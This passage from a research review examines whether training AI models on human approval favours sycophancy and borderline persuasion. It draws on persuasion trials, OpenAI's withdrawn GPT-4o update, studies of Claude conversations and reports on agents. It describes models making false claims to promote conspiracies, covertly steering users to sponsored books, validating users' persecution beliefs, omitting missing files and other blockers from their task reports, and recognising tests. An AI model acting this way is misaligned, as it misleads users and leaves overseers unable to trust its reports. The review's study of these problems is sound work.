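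The estimate of $c$ was not significantly positive in any of the three experiments. A positive $c$ would mean that false claims persuade more than true ones, and a negative $c$ would mean that listeners discount false claims. If $c$ is zero, a false claim still adds $b$, as much as a true one, so this result is not evidence that false claims don't persuade.

The debater trials support the view that listeners treat accurate and inaccurate claims alike. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Listeners hardly noticed falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

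If false claims persuade as well as true ones, training a model to change attitudes rewards both equally. But if the model can produce more claims by being less careful about accuracy, this training will tend to make it less careful. Accuracy would then fall as a by-product of the model making more claims, which is how Hackenburg and colleagues tentatively interpret their results.

False claims matter more when the model argues for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. With permission to lie, the ordinary GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it.

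In a separate experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for conspiracies, its share of false claims fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent, and its persuasive effect fell to 4.6 points. Its effect when arguing against conspiracies stayed about the same, at 11.0 points. Part of the drop in effect came from the 15 percent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the conspiracy as instructed, and sometimes argued against it. In conversations where it did argue for the conspiracy, it kept about 64 percent of its former effect.

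These results are compatible with the trials on policy. A debater can find plenty of true facts for either side of a tax proposal, so making up false ones adds little. Accurate evidence that the moon landing was faked is much harder to find, so a model that has to be truthful loses much of its material.

### Argument, borderline influence or error

Presenting relevant facts is the standard example of legitimate persuasion, so making many claims in a conversation is not suspect in itself. Whether it is fair depends partly on why the number of claims affects persuasion, and the debater trials leave several explanations open. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases, people would be responding to reasons, and few would object if the claims were true and reasonably balanced.

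People might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without assessing each one. That would plausibly be borderline influence. Some informed people would say it overwhelms the listener, while others would point out that lawyers and scientists also present a lot of evidence and that nobody checks all of it.

Speed may add to the problem. The 2026 researchers note that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of objections. They reasoned that opinions formed this way should fade faster than those formed in slower conversations with people, but they did not find this. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 percent of the original, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. But a lasting opinion is weak evidence of considered judgement, since someone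 may keep a belief because they never learn that it rested on false claims.

A rater who accepts a false claim has made an error, whatever one thinks of the number of claims. The most persuasive conversations in the 2025 trials probably led to many such errors.

Costello and colleagues' experiments also include a clear case of paltering. Even when they told the model to be truthful, it could raise belief in a conspiracy theory by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. As with the laptop advice, a listener who checked every sentence would find little wrong. But fact-checks classified about nine in ten of these theories as false, so most informed people would probably call this persuasion misleading, and its success would then be due to rater error.

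In the first experiment, participants whom the model had misled later learned of the deception, and a second AI conversation rebutted the model's false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. This would be expected if missing information had caused the earlier change. However, the second conversation was itself persuasive, and participants learned about the false claims and the deception together, so the result does not show whether they would also reject a truthful but one-sided argument.

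Researchers can judge AI influence without relying on the listener's own verdict. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how opinions change after conversations with AI and in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss an issue before giving their views. It covers six models and twelve topics. A model's influence is easier to defend if it moves people in the same direction as deliberation does, but the model could still have used unfair methods.

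### Would raters reward it?

The debater trials give some reason to think that people approve of the replies that change their minds. When the researchers limited the length and speed of the models' replies, people's ratings of argument strength fell by about 11.8 points out of 100, as did their ratings of how much they had learned. Enjoyment fell by 6.4 points. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

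A company that trained on ratings like these would probably reward information density, along with any false claims that came with it. This would be rater error, because people would be crediting replies for teaching them things that were untrue. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody trained a model on the ratings. The slow replies may also have annoyed people.

It is less clear whether people prefer misleading persuasion in particular. In Costello and colleagues' first two experiments, participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy more highly. In the first, they found that model more collaborative and gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the model that argued against the theory. Participants had picked theories they half believed, so the misleading model may have seemed more agreeable, as in the experiments on flattering advice. But when the researchers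 combined all four experiments and kept only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, participants rated the truthful side higher by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Some influence does not show up in ratings because people do not notice it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI assistant. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, and the assistant promoted them. People chose a sponsored book 61.2 percent of the time with the assistant and 22.4 percent with the search engine, where random choice would give 20 percent.

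Most participants did not detect the steering. Labeling the books as sponsored made no significant difference, and when the researchers told the assistant to conceal its intent, fewer than 10 percent noticed. The steering came from instructions, not training, but if a model learned to steer this way, user feedback would do little to discourage it.

### Counting tactics separately

A trial that measures only changes of opinion can miss a large change in how a model persuades. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants read cards with arguments for one side, and the others talked with the model, which had a hidden goal. The model was instructed either to use specific manipulative tactics or to pursue the same kind of goal without deceiving anyone.

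In conversations about public policy, an automated judge checked replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it was not. The two versions were still about equally effective at changing people's opinions and getting them to sign a petition, and both were more effective than the cards.

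People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on their surroundings. Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, but these are only correlations, and the model may have used fear when someone was already resisting. Still, the correlations suggest that rewarding attitude change would not encourage all manipulative tactics equally.

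The 8.8 percent figure is more relevant to borderline persuasion, because the model had no instructions to use these tactics. But an appeal to fear is not always unfair. A warning that a policy will close hospitals may be honest and relevant, or it may be a way to stop someone from thinking. Such counts would be evidence of drift only if training increased the number of appeals whose fairness informed people dispute.

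### One model before and after preference training

The most direct test would measure one model's persuasiveness and tactics before and after training it on ordinary human approval. None of the trials described here does this. Researchers could run such a test on versions of a model released from successive stages of training, which they have already used to study sycophancy.

The 2025 trials came close to isolating the effect of preference training on persuasiveness. They included two versions of Qwen1.5-72B, one that Hackenburg and colleagues had tuned on general conversations and one with its developer's own post-training. The article reporting the trials does not compare the two versions directly, and they differ in more than preference training.

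In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested one model after successive stages. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, so that it would stop refusing requests to persuade, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used a variant of direct preference optimization. On ten political issues, 835 Americans read either neutral texts or arguments from one of the models. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised the average change in attitude by 73 percent, while preference optimization raised it by only another 4 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

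This is weak evidence that preference training leaves persuasiveness unchanged. Judging from the group sizes and the spread of results, the last stage could have changed persuasiveness by anywhere from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a third. The arguments in each pair were ranked by how much they had changed readers' minds, not by how much readers liked them. The pairs also came from the same data as the previous stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. GPT-4 was no more persuasive than a neutral text in this study, unlike the commercial models in the larger trials, which suggests that reading short texts is a less sensitive test than conversation.

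Preference training can also make a model less insistent. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) applied direct preference optimization to a Qwen3-8B model acting as a counselor in motivational interviewing, a method that helps people find their own reasons to change. The preferred replies both pursued the counseling goal and responded sensitively to the client. The model trained with confrontational rejected replies beat the original on sensitivity in 61 percent of comparisons, but on persistence toward the goal in only 40 percent. The model trained with rejected replies that gave in to the client was about level with the original on both.

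The direction of the change depended on what was wrong with the rejected replies. If raters mainly reject replies for being pushy, training on their choices could make a model push less, even toward goals the client shares. However, the study compared the counselors' replies and did not measure whether clients changed their minds.

All the persuasion trials above gave the model a side to argue for, but a drift toward borderline persuasion would have to show up when nobody asks for persuasion. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) looked for unprompted persuasion attempts in a small Qwen model. Fine-tuning the model on harmless examples of persuasion made these attempts more common on most kinds of topic, including harmful ones. Changing its internal activations to strengthen traits such as sycophancy slightly increased the attempts in a few categories and reduced them in most others.

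## What happened in deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew it because the updated model was too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI had not intended. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2. Both accounts are unusually detailed for a company describing its own training, though OpenAI was still investigating when it wrote them.

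### How OpenAI made and tested the update

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o several times a year. It tests many small changes to the training separately, combines the promising ones and evaluates the combined model. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

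For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made changes involving the model's memory of earlier conversations and fresher training data, among other things.

The new model did well in most of the checks before release. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But none of the required checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

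The user trial was also poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win undeserved thumbs-ups would probably have done well in the trial too.

Experienced employees also talked with the model. Some thought its behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favorable numbers, went with the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

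The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI knew what it had changed and that the resulting model was more sycophantic, but it did not know which change was responsible. It first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, more cautious account, it described its explanation as an early assessment. It believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had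 no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI could have tested this explanation by training the same model again without the thumbs signal, but neither account reports such an experiment. Withdrawing the update removed every change at once, so the model's recovery does not show which change caused the problem. The first account also describes thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs as an ordinary part of OpenAI's training, so the April update may have increased the influence of user feedback rather than introduced it.

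Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a model pursuing human approval, for instance by exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate it. That definition includes a cause that OpenAI only suspected in this case.

The suspicion is plausible, though, and the formula from the theory section shows how changes that look harmless when tested separately could have a large effect together. In an invented example, a starting model agrees with a user's bad idea 30 percent of the time, the main reward scores agreement 0.5 points below candor, and the strength of optimization is 5. Training then reduces agreement to about 3 percent. If two changes each add 0.3 points in favor of agreement, either one alone leaves the total favoring candor by 0.2 points, and agreement ends at 14 percent. With both, the total favors agreement by 0.1 points, and agreement ends at 41 percent.

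The episode looks like the approval followed by rejection that the claim about borderline persuasion predicts, but the people who liked the model in the trial may not be those who later objected. Perhaps the trial was too small to include many people who dislike flattery. Or the same people may have enjoyed the first few compliments and grown tired of them after a week. OpenAI seemed to favor the second explanation, writing that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, but it did not publish repeated ratings from the same users.

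The Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so the standard was not entirely vague. The employees who tested the model knew the document well, and they noticed that something was wrong but did not connect it to that rule. The rule may have been too general to help them tell warmth from flattery, or they may have been looking for other problems. Some of the behavior was also fairly clearly bad, such as urging people to act impulsively. Checking for boundary-seeking would require counts of clear violations and borderline replies before and after the update, which OpenAI did not publish.

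OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which resembles the hindsight ratings that worked in the simulated shop. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, block a release for bad behavior even when user trials looked good, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and give users a choice of personalities. Offering that choice may not reduce sycophancy, because some users would probably choose a flattering personality.

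### Problem conversations with Claude

The GPT-4o accounts contain no figures on how often the model misled anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides such figures for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, based on 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic.

The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals a user's values, the study mostly measures the potential for these outcomes, which the researchers call "disempowerment potential."

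To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This test is lenient because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be more than one level off only for the severe ones. The filter also wrongly removed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems.

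About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 percent) had severe potential for false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. The other two severe forms were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

The problems were most common in conversations about personal topics. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The figure was about 5 percent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 percent for software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of all use. Sycophancy tests that use mathematics or general knowledge could therefore miss the conversations where sycophancy does the most harm.

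When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it was usually by agreeing with the user and seldom by inventing facts. The worst examples involved users who believed that relatives, colleagues or secret services were persecuting them. Claude told them their suspicions were confirmed and treated ordinary events as proof. Most of these users sought confirmation, received it and built on it. If a user approves of such a reply, that approval is mainly rater error, since few informed people would defend the reply.

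The other two categories contain more borderline replies. Claude told users that a partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic", ruled on who was right in a quarrel, and wrote complete messages for people to send to someone they were dating. Informed people could disagree about whether an adviser should judge a partner after hearing only one side, or write a love letter on request. Sharma and colleagues stress that relying on someone else's judgement is not always harmful. But they rated what might happen to the user, so we can't tell from their ratings how many of these replies informed people would consider acceptable.

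### Signs of regret

In some conversations, users revealed what had happened afterward. About 720 conversations in the sample (0.048 percent) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 270 (0.018 percent) showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice has little reason to come back and say so.

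Most people who had adopted a false belief kept believing it, even after ending a relationship or losing money because of it. But those who had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached them to write often regretted it, and some said the message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

This regret is closer to an objection to the method than the shoppers' regret was, because a message can feel false to its sender even if every statement in it is true. But many of these messages had also led to rejection, blocking or a worse argument. Users found out how they felt about sending the message at the same time as they saw how it was received, so it is unclear whether they regretted the message itself or its result. If the other person had replied warmly, some users might have been grateful for the help.

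Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which a user had adopted a false belief, which suggests these users had not noticed the problem.

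Conversations with signs that users had acted against their values received far fewer thumbs-ups than average. The researchers identified these conversations partly by expressions of regret, so low ratings are to be expected and are weak evidence that people withdraw their approval on reflection.

### Why high ratings do not identify the cause

The ratings are only weak evidence that users reward harmful agreement, and they do not support the claim that training on them taught Claude to provide it.

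According to the formula in the theory section, training makes a kind of reply more common if it earns more reward than other replies to the same prompt. But Sharma and colleagues compared ratings of different conversations with different people, so they could not observe how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

Problematic replies can have a higher approval rate than average even if no user prefers them to careful ones. Suppose 100 people ask Claude about relationships. Forty are easy to please and give a thumbs-up 90 percent of the time, whatever Claude answers. The other 60 give one 60 percent of the time, again whatever it answers. Claude gives a problematic reply to half of the first group, because they ask for reassurance, and to a tenth of the second. The problematic replies then have an approval rate of 83 percent, compared with 72 percent overall. But each user is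 equally likely to approve either kind of reply, so these ratings would give no reason to expect training to favor problematic replies.

The researchers found the same pattern within every domain, so differences between domains, such as coding and relationships, do not explain it. But people within one domain still differ in what they ask for and how generously they rate. The ratings also covered whole conversations, so a user may have given a thumbs-up for an earlier answer.

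Even if users prefer the problematic replies, Claude may have learned this behavior elsewhere. The tests on base models showed that models already agree with users before any preference training. Sharma and colleagues warn that training Claude on these thumbs-ups could create bad incentives, but they do not report that Anthropic did so.

The researchers tested one kind of training signal more directly. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite problematic replies, such as a user asking to have a doubtful claim confirmed, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among the answers. Stronger selection did not change the share of problematic replies much. For comparison, an ideal reward model that always avoided such replies would have reduced it.

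This result weakens the case that standard preference training drives the behavior, at least in this form. Users' thumbs-ups seemed to favor the bad replies, but the reward model did not score them higher. It also did little to discourage them, so a model that already wrote such replies would continue to do so. The flat average may hide increases on some prompts and decreases on others. The answers came from a model that had already finished training, so the test gives little evidence about how earlier rounds had shaped it. The program that labeled the replies sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, and the researchers caution that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

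The study's data over time have a similar limitation. Among rated conversations, moderate and severe problems became more common during the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise was spread over several months, and a new model's effect should appear at once. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users may also have complained less about simple failures as Claude got better at ordinary tasks, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings. Personal topics did become more common, but problems also increased within those topics.

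An assistant's developer could test these explanations separately. It could randomly give users either an agreeable or a careful reply to the same kind of request, then ask them to rate the reply immediately and again some weeks later. It could also run stored prompts through versions of the model from before and after preference training. Developers have the users and old models for this, which university researchers usually lack.

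### A model tuned for votes

Public leaderboards are a rarer kind of record because outsiders can see the votes. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score that put Llama 4 Maverick in second place on Chatbot Arena. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model that Meta released. After users noticed the discrepancy, the site's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. They then added the released model, which ranked 32nd.

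The operators also published about 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. Its answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emojis, and many people who read them were surprised that they had won. This is some evidence that a company can gain considerable approval by changing a model's manner. But the surprised readers were not the original voters, nobody asked those voters to reconsider, and the model that ranked 32nd was a different one. A cheerful tone is also hardly manipulation, so the case is better evidence about how people reward style in quick votes than about borderline persuasion.

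Meta did not publish what distinguished the two versions' training. The same gap limits the comparison of persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o.

### Written rules and newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic now have written rules against several kinds of borderline influence. OpenAI's Model Spec says that its models should not flatter users or agree with them all the time, and that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. It also forbids steering users toward the model's own agenda, including through selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, prohibits Claude from deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. The laptop answer that leaves out the battery would break this rule if the omission was meant to mislead.

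The constitution also uses a test close to considered judgement, treating a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. That is a sensible goal, but a rater who sees one conversation cannot observe what the user would think later. The rule about technically true statements has a similar problem, because it depends on the purpose of an omission, and training can produce misleading omissions that have no purpose.

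The April 2025 update shows that a written rule does little if nobody measures whether the model follows it. OpenAI likewise wrote that its stated goals needed strong evaluations to back them. The experiments on clearer rules also showed that enforcement can matter as much as wording.

Published measurements have not settled whether newer models are less sycophantic in ordinary use. Tests differ too much between studies for their scores to show a trend. Sycophancy had not disappeared by 2026, since the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini in Naveed and Fain's study was much worse at resisting users who pushed for wrong answers than a version told to be objective.

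Companies' own reports increasingly focus on agents, which carry out tasks for a user and report back. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior. OpenAI credited improvements ranging from how it chose text for initial training to how it graded replies during reinforcement learning. Comparing the two models therefore cannot isolate the effect of human approval.

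In November 2026, OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

A report that doesn't mention that a file was missing resembles the laptop answer and the empty installation log. The reader will probably assume that nothing went wrong and may rate the work more highly than it deserves. If people or judging models gave better ratings to reports that sounded complete, training would favor the omission. Those ratings would be rater error, because an informed person would rarely accept concealing that a task could not be finished as requested.

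OpenAI does not attribute the omissions to preference training. A model might also learn to leave obstacles out of its reports because an automatic test rewards it for finishing, or because it has been trained to write shorter reports. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. The models can evidently report obstacles when told to, so the problem is at least partly their default behavior, but it is still unclear how they acquired it.

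Test results for these models also need more caution than GPT-4o's did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) expects tests to become more misleading over time and the level of challenge to rise, and concludes that similar alignment scores from one model to the next indicate lost ground. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did. If a model reports obstacles more faithfully when it suspects a test, it will omit them more often in real work than the published rate indicates. Developers could check this by comparing the model's reports with the logs of its tasks for real users, which would still show the missing file.
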